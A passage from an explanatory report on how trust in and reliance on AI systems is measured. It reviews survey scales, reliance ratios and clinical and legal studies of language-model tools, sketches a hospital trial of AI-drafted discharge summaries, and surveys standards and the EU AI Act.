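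They collected 63 statements from six earlier scales, including the one for automation, and added nine from interviews and focus groups. They then had 1,546 people in China and the United States rate all 72. Factor analysis, a statistical method, showed which statements people tended to rate alike. The researchers dropped statements that fitted no group clearly or repeated another, until 22 remained in four groups:

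- Affective trust has six statements, such as "AI is my close friend".
- Competence trust also has six, such as "The AI is reliable".
- Benevolence and integrity has five, including one that the AI would keep a confidence.
- Perceived risk has five, such as "The AI is deceptive".

A method that searches for groups will usually find some, so Sun and colleagues tested the four groups on a new sample of 1,426 people, and the groups fitted the new answers well. Men and women appeared to use the scale in the same way, but Chinese and American respondents with the same level of trust rated some statements differently, so comparing the two countries' raw scores could be misleading.

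To check that the scale measures something real, the researchers compared its scores with the same people's other answers. Trust correlated at 0.59 (1 is a perfect correlation) with how important generative AI was in people's lives and at 0.44 with how often they used it. This supports the claim that the scale measures an attitude connected with use. It doesn't show that people trust good systems more than bad ones, because nobody measured the systems' quality. Most of the statements also don't specify a task, so a doctor could agree that "the AI is reliable" while thinking of her emails and still not trust it with a dose.

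A high score is also not necessarily good. One statement is "My needs and desires are very important to AI", which is probably false of any current chatbot, so a person who agrees with it may misunderstand AI. Another statement counts towards competence trust, although it concerns only how quickly the AI works.

Sun and colleagues also sorted the second sample into six profiles:

| Profile | Share | Typical answers |
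|---|---|---|
| Full-spectrum low-risk trusters | 53.7% | High trust of every kind, little perceived risk |
| Moderate trusters | 24.7% | Moderate on everything |
| Uncertain distrusters | 7.4% | Moderate competence trust, little trust of the other kinds |
| Rational trusters | 6.0% | High trust in competence and integrity, little affection, little perceived risk |
| Full-spectrum distrusters | 4.6% | Low trust, high perceived risk |
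| Full-spectrum high-risk trusters | 3.7% | High trust of every kind, high perceived risk |

The last group is small, and its members score high on both trust and distrust. Sun and colleagues suggest that someone might trust a companion chatbot's emotional support while suspecting the commercial motives behind it. If so, the two scores are consistent, because these people trust the system to do one thing and distrust it, or its makers, about another. A questionnaire with a single score would have placed them in the middle, next to people with no strong views.

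The shares don't represent the public, because the respondents came from online survey panels and the researchers excluded people who had never used generative AI. Americans were less likely than Chinese respondents to belong to the largest group. The paper is inconsistent about which country had more members in several of the smaller groups.

### Ratings of imaginary systems, and opinion polls

Researchers often ask people about systems they have never used. Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment, *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, in which 280 Italians each read a history of AI, a description of its technical abilities, or a recipe for tiramisu. Participants then imagined using six AI systems and rated their trust in each from 1 to 7. There were two systems each for medicine, insurance and personal relationships, one that generated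 content and one that made recommendations.

The texts made no significant difference to trust. With about 93 people per text, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it gives little support to the idea that a short story about AI changes how far people trust it. Trust depended more on what the system was used for, with insurance systems trusted most and relationship systems least. People trusted generative systems less than recommendation systems overall, the opposite of what the researchers had expected, although the two kinds did not differ significantly in medicine.

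These ratings are hard to call right or wrong, because the systems didn't exist, so they had no error rates for trust to match, and the participants had nothing to lose. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model with a trivial task evaluates neither trust nor trustworthiness. They looked at seven data sets commonly used to study explanations of language-processing systems and judged only two or three suitable for research on trust. One of the suitable sets involves working out what a clinical trial found, which takes a person a long time and has consequences if the answer is wrong. In most of the others, a person could find the answer quickly without help, or a mistake would do no harm.

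Opinion polls have the same limits on a larger scale. Parashou, in a post for the Institute for Ethics in AI in Munich, cites a 2023 Ipsos report in which more than half of people worldwide expressed concern about bias, misinformation and data privacy in AI, but that figure is old for such a fast-moving subject. The 2025 survey by Gillespie and colleagues is more informative because it compares answers over time. It found that reported trust fell as use rose.

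Concern in one survey doesn't contradict high trust in another. Ipsos reported on the public, while Sun and colleagues questioned users, who have presumably decided that the systems are worth using. The questions also differ, and a person can worry about AI's effect on politics but trust it to translate a letter. When asked about "AI", respondents must also decide whether they are judging a product, the company behind it or the technology's effect on society.

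Surveys should ask about trust in developers separately. Carson, Luong and Seifert (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, blame public scepticism on companies that disclose only what suits them, and that market AI as authoritative while disclaiming legal responsibility for its failures. The explanation is plausible, but a poll that finds scepticism can't confirm it, because people may be sceptical for other reasons. Polls can show what people say they think, how this differs between groups and whether it is changing, but not whether people will check a chatbot's answers or whether they should.

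### Two ratios for reliance

Researchers study reliance by observing what people do with an AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Counting how often people follow the advice can't separate the two, and neither can counting correct final answers, because someone may have known the answer all along. Researchers therefore record each person's own answer before showing the AI's, then record the final answer.

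In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) use this sequence to measure two kinds of reliance separately. Relative AI reliance is the rate at which users switched to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance is the rate at which they kept their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

Suppose a user began wrong and the AI was right in 40 cases, and she switched in 30 of them. In another 20 cases she began right and the AI was wrong, and she held firm in 8. Then

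relative AI reliance = 30 / 40 = 0.75

relative self-reliance = 8 / 20 = 0.40

Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on right advice and 0 on wrong advice, and someone who never follows it scores 0 and 1. Someone who follows it 70% of the time at random would score about 0.70 and 0.30. Our user followed 75% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, which gives her scores of 0.75 and 0.40, so she was only slightly better than chance at telling them apart.

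Even this may overstate how well the user can judge the AI. According to *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), people who are confident in their first answer tend to keep it, particularly when it is correct. She may have kept her answer in those 8 cases because she knew the subject, without noticing anything wrong with the AI's advice.

The ratios also don't show whether she would do better to ignore her own judgement. In these 60 cases, she began with 20 right answers and ended with 38, while the AI had 40. Resisting the AI saved 8 of her right answers but also kept 10 wrong ones. If the two ratios and the 40 cases where only the AI was right stayed the same, she would beat both the AI and her unaided self only with more than 25 and fewer than 50 cases where only she was initially right. With fewer than 25, she should always follow the AI, and with more than 50, she should ignore it. This calculation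 treats every mistake as equally bad, although inventing a drug is worse than leaving out a comma.

Both ratios leave out the cases where the user and the AI agreed from the start. When both are wrong, the AI's agreement can make the user more certain of the mistake. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes earlier evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. The paper studies how people facing personal and moral questions choose between AI advisers that share their decision and advisers that share their values. Such questions may have no single correct answer, in which case neither ratio can be calculated.

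Discharge summaries raise a different problem because the doctor reads the draft before writing anything, so she has no first answer. The hospital could ask her to list the patient's drugs herself, then show her the draft and see what she changes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) treats a person's own prior prediction as a condition for studying reliance, partly because it stops people from going by the AI's recommendation alone. But a doctor on a busy ward may rely on the draft alone, so an experiment that made her think first would probably find fewer accepted errors than occur on the ward. Planting errors in drafts and counting how many doctors correct them would be closer to ordinary use, though it would measure only overreliance.

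### Changing the system to see whether trust changes

Reliance ratios show whether a person separates good advice from bad. Jacovi and colleagues propose a test of whether her trust is warranted, meaning that the system's trustworthiness causes it:

1. Measure how far people trust the system.
2. Change its real trustworthiness, for example by damaging the model, improving its predictions or replacing it with one that is always right.
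3. Measure their trust again.

The more people's trust changes when a system's quality changes, the more of that trust was warranted, though its level may still be too high or too low. If doctors rated their trust in a drafting system 6 out of 7, and still rated it 6 after its error rate had risen from 0.5% to 5%, their rating would be based on something other than the system's accuracy.

However, the doctors must see enough drafts to notice the difference. Over 50 drafts, the chance of at least one invented drug is 22% with the better version and 92% with the worse one. A doctor who checked all 50 would probably see the difference, but one who checked only five probably wouldn't, however careful she was. A short experiment could therefore make warranted trust look unwarranted. The hospital also can't ethically give doctors a worse system for real patients without telling them. If it uses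 old records instead, nobody is at risk, so the doctors may not be trusting the system in the full sense.

When Jacovi and colleagues proposed the test in 2021, they cited two experiments on unwarranted trust and called the area underdeveloped. Work on generative systems has since used similar methods without following all three steps. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) examined whether people were more confident in a model's right answers than in its wrong ones, but they didn't make the model better or worse between two measurements.

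### What models know and what readers can tell

The 301 participants, all in the United States, each judged 40 answers from a language model. Some judged answers by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 to multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and others judged answers by a small version of GPT-4o to trivia questions. Participants read the model's explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they calculated from its token probabilities and did not show to participants.

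Their main measure was the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. For the explanations that models gave by default, the results were:

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.781 | 0.592 |

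The models therefore had useful information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it did not reach the readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, though the choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of them and PaLM2 on 50%. Readers who expected a model's usual performance would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. The selection can't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

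In a second experiment, the researchers varied the certainty and length of each explanation. The stated certainty was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and the text was long, short or only the answer with its stated certainty. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. The researchers spread the versions evenly over the questions, so "I am sure" was no more common with right answers than with wrong ones. Readers' confidence in the answers still rose strongly with the stated certainty.

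Readers were also more confident after a long explanation than a short one, and least confident after a bare answer, but the extra text didn't help them spot mistakes. On the measure above, they scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare answers, which is no real difference. A doctor could likewise find a drafting system more convincing because it explains every entry at length.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They used only the existing ratings where it did, such as those of answers worded "not sure" to which the model gave a low probability. In these ratings, readers' confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So people can use wording that reflects the model's doubt, although nobody in the experiment used a system that worked this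 way.

Better judgements of the model didn't lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Most were not experts, so they could doubt an answer without knowing the right one. The doctor is better off, because if she were warned about the warfarin, she would find the right answer in a chart.

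These models are now old, and newer ones are more accurate. Their explanations may also be clearer about doubt, so the figures for today's systems could differ. But there is less reason to expect a change in readers' tendency to take length and stated certainty as signs of accuracy, because that is a human habit.

### Trustworthiness cues

Length and stated certainty are examples of what Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, call trustworthiness cues. A cue is any information in a system that contributes to a user's judgement of whether to trust it. Cues can come from the output, from information about the model, such as an accuracy figure, or from how people interact with the system, including how it looks. The paper cites a survey of 2,500 people in which visual design was the most common basis for judging a website's credibility.

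People process cues in two ways. Users with enough time, knowledge and motivation may examine the evidence systematically. Otherwise they use rules of thumb, such as assuming that a system is probably good if an authority has certified it. Not all of these rules are reasonable. Liao and Sundar describe an "explainability heuristic", in which people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of ability without considering its content. Another rule is to think well of an AI system that agrees with you. That may work well enough for an experienced doctor, whose own judgement is usually right, but it would mislead a student.

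Liao and Sundar call a cue warranted if the developer uses it truthfully, it reflects something about the model's trustworthiness, and it leads the intended users to trust the model about as much as they should. An accuracy figure from a fair test could meet the first two conditions and fail the third if doctors took "97% accurate" to mean that no draft would contain a dangerous error. To check the third condition, they suggest the test from Jacovi and colleagues, in which researchers change the quality that the cue is supposed to reflect and see whether users' trust changes too. They admit that this is expensive and that the result may not hold for other users.

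The first condition is the hardest to enforce, because a developer with a poor system gains most by breaking it. Liao and Sundar draw on evolutionary theory, in which animals' signals stay reliable when they take more resources than an animal lacking the advertised quality could spare. A developer can claim high accuracy on a web page with almost no effort, but a favourable audit record or a certificate from an established review body takes time and effort to obtain. Liao and Sundar therefore want the industry to prefer such cues, though they acknowledge that the burden could shut out small companies.

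But an expensive cue can still be faked. They count a user-friendly display of a model's reasoning as more expensive than an accuracy figure, but a rich developer can build one for a bad model as easily as for a good one. A cue is hard to fake only if providing it would hurt a developer more when the system is worse. A monthly audit with published results meets this condition because a bad system would keep failing it in public.

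Language models have also made some older cues easier to produce. A long, well-organised and attentive reply used to suggest that the writer had spent time on the question and knew something about it, but a model can produce one for any question in seconds. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) studied 24 people who regularly used chatbots for emotional support, through two weeks of diaries, 75 chat transcripts and an interview with each person. The chatbots' personalised, positive and persuasive language seemed to encourage trust and to make people less likely to keep in mind that they were talking to a machine trained to converse. The study is small, its participants were already frequent users, and it had no comparison group, so it can't show that the language caused the trust. If it did, that trust would not be evidence of good advice, because a chatbot can use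 equally warm language when its advice is wrong.

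## What happened when doctors, patients and lawyers relied on these systems?

Most of the experiments on trust used volunteers who lost nothing if an answer was wrong. Studies in medicine and law come closer to real use, and some took place in working clinics. These studies differ in what they measure, which can be the model's own answer, the decision a person reaches with its help, or what later happens to the patient. Each measure tests whether people can rely on the system for something different, and a system can do well on one but badly on another.

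### Patients and doctors with a chatbot

Bean and colleagues at Oxford ran a randomised trial in which 1,298 members of the British public read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used any source they liked. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

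People often left out details the model needed and didn't always adopt its good suggestions, so a developer who had tested only the models' answers would have overestimated how much the chatbots would help. If the woman with the swollen calf didn't mention her operation, a model that does well on full case histories could still miss the clot. The participants were not ill, so real patients might describe their symptoms better, or worse if frightened.

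*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found little benefit from giving doctors access to GPT-4. Fifty doctors worked through complex written cases using their usual resources, some with GPT-4 as well. Raters who didn't know which doctors had used the model scored their reasoning. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 percentage points, which excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, though its advantage over doctors with only their usual resources could have been anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

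Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial tested none of these explanations. *From Tool to Teammate* starts from the idea that the interface was at fault and describes a randomised trial of a customised GPT-4 with standing instructions to collaborate with clinicians. Clinicians who used it did better than those with conventional tools.

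How much a model helps also seems to depend on the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to manage five patients described on paper. Those with GPT-4 scored about six points higher than those without it. A model's reminders may be easier to use in a management plan, which has many parts, than in a diagnosis, which can depend on one idea that the doctor has already rejected. The reminders may also raise a plan's score without making it much better for the patient. All of these trials scored written answers, so they did not measure whether patients recovered.

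### One tool in Nairobi, four verdicts

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes as she writes them, but she still makes every decision. The tool shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up, which she has to acknowledge, for a serious one.

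In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which officers had the tool, rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14.

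These figures imply that, without the tool, the raters found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. Yet in follow-up calls, only 4.3% of patients seen without the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% of patients whose officers had it. The difference was not statistically significant. Many illnesses in primary care clear up even with imperfect treatment, so preventing errors may have little visible effect on recovery.

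The raters also saw only the notes, so if the tool reminded an officer to write down an examination she had already done, the visit would look better even though the care was the same. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study, took part in the analysis and selected the raters.

A second trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), used patient outcomes as its main measure. It randomised 103 officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Neither the patients nor the doctors who judged the outcomes knew which officers had the tool. Treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had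 the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers did not.

After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, and it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They also measured earlier steps between the model and the patient:

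| Contract | Result |
|---|---|
| The advice in a red alert is safe and appropriate | True or mostly true of 91.8% of 1,000 alerts; 4.2% were somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate |
| The officer follows the advice | Fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% |
| The notes contain an appropriate treatment plan | The odds of a better rating were 71% higher with the tool |
| The patient avoids treatment failure | No significant difference |

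A supplier could truthfully use the first row to advertise the system, even though a health ministry could cite the last row as a reason not to buy it. Much of the good advice did not reach the patient. In 716 of the 1,000 cases, expert reviewers judged the officer's decision to follow or disregard the advice unjustified.

The tool cost about four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower. This might interest a clinic that would accept equal outcomes at a lower price, but Agweyu and colleagues point out that the trial did not establish equal safety. Only 33 serious adverse events occurred, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

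### Drafts that doctors edit

The hospital most needs to be able to trust the summary that a doctor signs after editing the model's draft. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) tested such summaries at NYU Langone Health in New York, in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. They took 100 hospital stays of four to eight days and compared the doctors' summary of each stay with one written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten resident doctors spent ten minutes with each patient's record and then had three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing whether doctors or the models had written it.

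Senior doctors compared the edited versions, also without knowing their origin, and found the AI-drafted ones more complete but less accurate. The doctor-drafted version contained fewer invented or erroneous statements in 26% of comparisons, and the AI-drafted version contained fewer in 9.5%. Most of the differences were slight, and the overall scores did not differ significantly.

The models could not process a whole record at once, so the software had to summarise summaries, which often muddled the order of events. Newer models don't need that step, and the drafts now cite the notes they draw on, so the error rate is probably out of date. The residents' failure to remove the errors in three minutes is more worrying, since doctors on a busy ward may not have much longer.

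In a Stanford pilot, a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafted discharge summaries for real patients. Each morning for ten weeks in 2025, 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit received drafts by email, which they could use or ignore. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the doctors used the drafts for 57% of 384 discharges. They commented on 100 drafts, finding omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in 2, and judged that 88 had no potential for harm. However, they commented on 40% of the drafts they used and only 7% of those they didn't, so the sample may have missed some of the worst drafts.

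Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes an AI-drafted discharge summary that one doctor thought could cause moderate harm. The draft included the patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the nine-day treatment was over and that the oral drug was meant to prevent an unrelated problem. Independent reviewers decided that the draft posed no risk.

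The doctors believed the tool saved them more than ten minutes per summary, but computer logs showed a saving of three minutes at most, which was not statistically significant. Their exhaustion scores fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. The pilot had no control group, so something else may have caused the fall. TechTarget also notes that two of the ten doctors who answered the survey had higher scores afterwards. These results give hospitals some reason to keep using the tool to reduce doctors' exhaustion, but little reason to use it to save time.

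The pilot's researchers thought doctors could identify the omissions when reviewing the drafts, but the data don't include omissions that nobody noticed. April Liang, one of the researchers, found the drafts particularly helpful for complicated patients she met shortly before they went home. Doctors are least able to notice omissions in drafts about these patients.

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 comments from ten doctors on AI summaries of patients' records, and here too omissions outnumbered invented details. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" when it was moderate, which could lead a doctor to choose the wrong treatment.

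Comparisons of unedited drafts have more favorable results, partly because of limits on what the raters could see. In the Dutch comparison of 292 pairs of summaries, reviewers found no invented content in the model's versions. However, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* acknowledges that they didn't have the full records, so they could notice an implausible statement but not a plausible drug that the patient never took. The study is therefore better evidence that the model's summaries read well than that they were accurate. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, a study of 100 hospital stays, the model's versions were comparable in overall quality but more likely to contain errors, most of which had little potential for harm.

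### Legal research and invented cases

Companies that sell legal research tools have made unusually explicit promises about accuracy. Their tools search a collection of legal documents before answering, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports a preregistered test of three tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, which was less often than GPT-4 without such a search but far more often than the advertising suggested.

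Whether the tools met the promise made for them depends on how one reads it. If the promise is only that every citation leads to a real case, a tool could meet it and still misdescribe what the court decided. A lawyer needs the case to support her argument. The test covered the 2024 versions of the tools, so today's error rates may be quite different. The scores were also for the tools' answers, not for the documents that lawyers would have filed after checking those answers.

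The two American lawyers who cited ChatGPT's invented cases were early examples of a common problem. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of decisions in which courts dealt with AI-invented material, and it had passed 500 cases by November 2025. The count shows that lawyers and people representing themselves often fail to check AI output, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how many filings were prepared with AI. It also leaves out invented material that neither the judge nor the other side noticed. The count could grow because more people use AI, because judges look more carefully or because filers check less carefully.

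Invented cases should be among the easiest AI errors to catch, since anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation in a minute or two. Omissions are much harder to find, as they are in discharge summaries, because a lawyer has to research the question herself to know whether a tool has left out the most important precedent.

### What the more successful deployments did

AI Consult reduced rated errors, whereas access to a chatbot did not clearly improve diagnosis in the trials by Bean and by Goh. One likely reason is that AI Consult read the notes the officer was already writing, so nobody had to describe the patient to it, a step where the Oxford participants went wrong. Penda had earlier tried a version that officers had to open with a click, and they used it in only about 60% of visits.

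Penda also found that advice was of little use once an officer had sent the patient to the pharmacy, because by then the officer had often explained the plan and was reluctant to change it. The team therefore made the tool respond as soon as an officer left a section of the record, and cut the average wait to under three seconds. They also relaxed the thresholds for alerts about missing medical history, because clinicians may start to ignore a system that interrupts them too often.

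Even then, officers at first ignored many of the serious warnings. In the first month, visits ended with a red alert unresolved only slightly less often for officers who saw the alerts than for colleagues whose alerts the software recorded without showing them. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach the others and showed officers how they ranked among their peers. Unresolved alerts became less common, and the tool's effect on errors grew. Korom and colleagues therefore measured the combined effect of a model and a management campaign. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool. Notes still improved, but officers fully followed fewer than a fifth of the red alerts that the panel reviewed.

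AI Consult and the discharge tools also divide the work differently. At Penda, an officer forms a judgement and AI Consult checks it, so if the model misses something, she is usually no worse off than without it. With a discharge summary, the model writes and the doctor checks, so an error stays in unless the doctor finds it. The NYU experiment suggests that doctors checking these summaries need either more time or better tools, such as links to the source of each statement. No trial has varied task, interface, coaching and checking separately, so these explanations come from comparing studies that also differed in many other ways.

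The models in these studies are old. Bean's team and Penda used GPT-4o, Goh and colleagues used GPT-4, and the Stanford pilot used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which dates from 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and a repeat of the NYU experiment might well turn out better. But GPT-4 already scored 92% by itself in the diagnostic trial, so a better model would not necessarily have helped those doctors much. Randomised trials published in 2026 have mostly moved on to other tasks instead of repeating the old ones with new models. For example, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot for patients being referred to specialists, and *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-assisted diagnosis of kidney disease.

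### A trial for the hospital

The hospital could begin by copying Penda's silent mode. The system would draft a summary for every patient going home, but doctors would write their own without seeing it. Reviewers would compare both versions with the full record. This would put no patient at risk and would reveal gross failures, but it would test only the model's unedited drafts.

The next step would be a randomised trial of signed summaries. The hospital would randomise doctors rather than patients, because a doctor who has seen the drafts may start to write differently even without them. Doctors with the tool would work at their normal pace and could ignore a draft. The analysis would include all their summaries, because leaving out those where they rejected the draft would make the tool look better than it is.

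The main outcome would be the share of signed summaries with an error or omission that could harm the patient. Reviewers would need the whole record, which the Dutch raters lacked, and should not know which doctors had the tool. The hospital would then ask whether the tool makes this share worse by more than some margin *d*. If *p* is the share without the tool, the number of summaries needed in each group is about

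7.84 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where 7.84 reflects the usual standards: a 2.5% chance of passing a tool that is worse by the full margin, and an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as good as the doctors. Suppose 10% of the doctors' own summaries contain such an error and the hospital would accept up to 13%. It would need 1,568 summaries per group. Summaries by the same doctor tend to resemble each other, so it should add half as many again, the allowance that Agweyu and colleagues made for patients of the same officer. That makes about 4,700 in total, or roughly three months of the hospital's discharges. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take nearly 800 hours.

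Readmissions would be a more meaningful outcome, but one hospital has too few patients to detect a small change in them quickly. If 15% of patients normally return within a month, ruling out a rise of one percentage point would take about 60,000 discharges, or three years' worth. The hospital could instead check how many patients had their recommended scan on time, and have a pharmacist phone a sample of patients to compare the drugs they are taking with those they should be taking. A faulty summary could directly affect both outcomes, and they reflect what happens to patients more closely than a reviewer's opinion does.

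A tool that is no worse still needs some benefit to justify it. The hospital should measure time from computer logs, since the Stanford doctors greatly overestimated how much time they saved, and compare exhaustion between the two groups. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that NYU plans a randomised trial of its own tool's effect on note quality and charting time, which would cover part of this.

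The trial should include long stays and patients whom the doctor has only just met, and report their results separately. If those results were poor, the hospital could restrict drafting to shorter stays. The hospital should also use the same version of the model throughout and agree in advance on what would stop the trial early, such as an error that a doctor missed and that harmed a patient. A good result would justify letting that version draft summaries for doctors to check and sign, but not sending the drafts out unchecked, because the trial would have tested the doctor and the model together.

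## What do standards, audits and safety cases add?

A good trial would show the hospital how its doctors perform with one version of the drafting system, but not whether the supplier tests its updates, protects patients' records or reports faults promptly. The hospital can't watch the supplier's engineers at work, and patients can't watch the hospital. Both may have to depend on rules that bind the party they can't watch, and on somebody who checks that it follows them.

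### Confidence as assured reliance

Manzini and colleagues borrow a distinction from philosophy between trust and confidence. Trust involves beliefs about the other party's motives or commitments. A patient who knows only that her surgeon must follow licensing rules and laws has confidence, or "assured reliance", rather than trust.

By this reasoning, people who can't judge the other party's motives should look for guarantees that reduce the need for trust rather than depend on it, especially if the other party may have competing interests. A supplier that charges for each summary has such an interest, because it could lose money whenever a doctor stops using the drafts.

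Confidence, like trust, can be unwarranted. The hospital's confidence passes Jacovi and colleagues' test for being warranted only if it would fall when the supplier got worse. If a certifier inspects the supplier once and never withdraws a certificate, the hospital will stay just as confident even if the supplier gets worse.

### Three official definitions of trustworthiness

The European expert group's 2019 guidelines set seven requirements. People must be able to oversee an AI system and make their own informed decisions about it. The system must be safe and technically robust, protect privacy and manage data well, be transparent, treat people fairly whoever they are, and take account of its effects on society and the environment. Somebody must also be accountable for it.

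The US agency NIST also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. The two lists overlap heavily, but NIST lists explainability separately, while the European list includes it under transparency and has a separate item for human oversight.

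ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, define trustworthiness more generally, as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. This is close to Shen's idea of a contract, since somebody has to state an expectation before anyone can verify that it has been met. The definition doesn't specify whose expectations count. A hospital's finance department and its patients, for example, may expect different things. The related standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems.

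| Framework | Subject | What an outsider can verify |
|---|---|---|
| EU expert group's guidelines | The system and the people responsible for it | Very little, since companies assess themselves |
| NIST framework | The system, and a process for managing its risks | Very little, since its use is voluntary and NIST certifies nobody |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's procedures | Whether a certifier found the required procedures in place |

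A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 could assure the hospital that its supplier has a procedure for testing updates and keeps records of the tests, but it would not establish that fewer than 1% of drafts contain an invented drug. The hospital should also check whether a supplier claims to meet a standard or only to have drawn on it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, describes the company's approach to risk as "informed" by standards that include ISO 42001, which does not establish that the company meets them.

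Official definitions may also have a purpose other than matching trust to quality. *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, by Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, quotes an argument by Laux and colleagues that the European emphasis on trustworthiness is strategic, because people who trust AI will use it more and so help realize its economic potential. If that is the aim, a label that raises trust in good and bad systems alike would count as a success. Caltagirone and colleagues would keep the word "trustworthiness" in law but have regulations cover everyone involved in building a system or supplying its information. For the drafting system, that could include whoever updates the drug charts.

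### European duties without finished standards

The EU's AI Act turns much of the expert group's list into legal duties for "high-risk" systems, but in July 2026 the EU postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), stand-alone systems for purposes such as hiring and credit assessment have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The later date applies to the drafting system if regulators class it as a medical device, but the high-risk duties may never apply if they regard it as office software.

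The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The law firm CMS also cites late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The standards matter because the Act is vague on purpose. For example, it requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves the technical detail to standards that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing. Once the EU has officially recognised a standard, a supplier that follows it can presume it meets the corresponding duty. Until then, a supplier and a regulator could honestly disagree about whether a 1% limit on invented drugs is appropriate, and the hospital has to write that limit into its own purchase agreement.

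The dates for other duties have not changed. The rules for general-purpose models, such as the one inside the drafting system, already apply. Since August 2026, companies have also had to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. That would help someone who asks a chatbot about a swollen calf, but probably not a patient who receives a paper summary signed by a doctor, since she never interacts with the system.

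### How a safety case works

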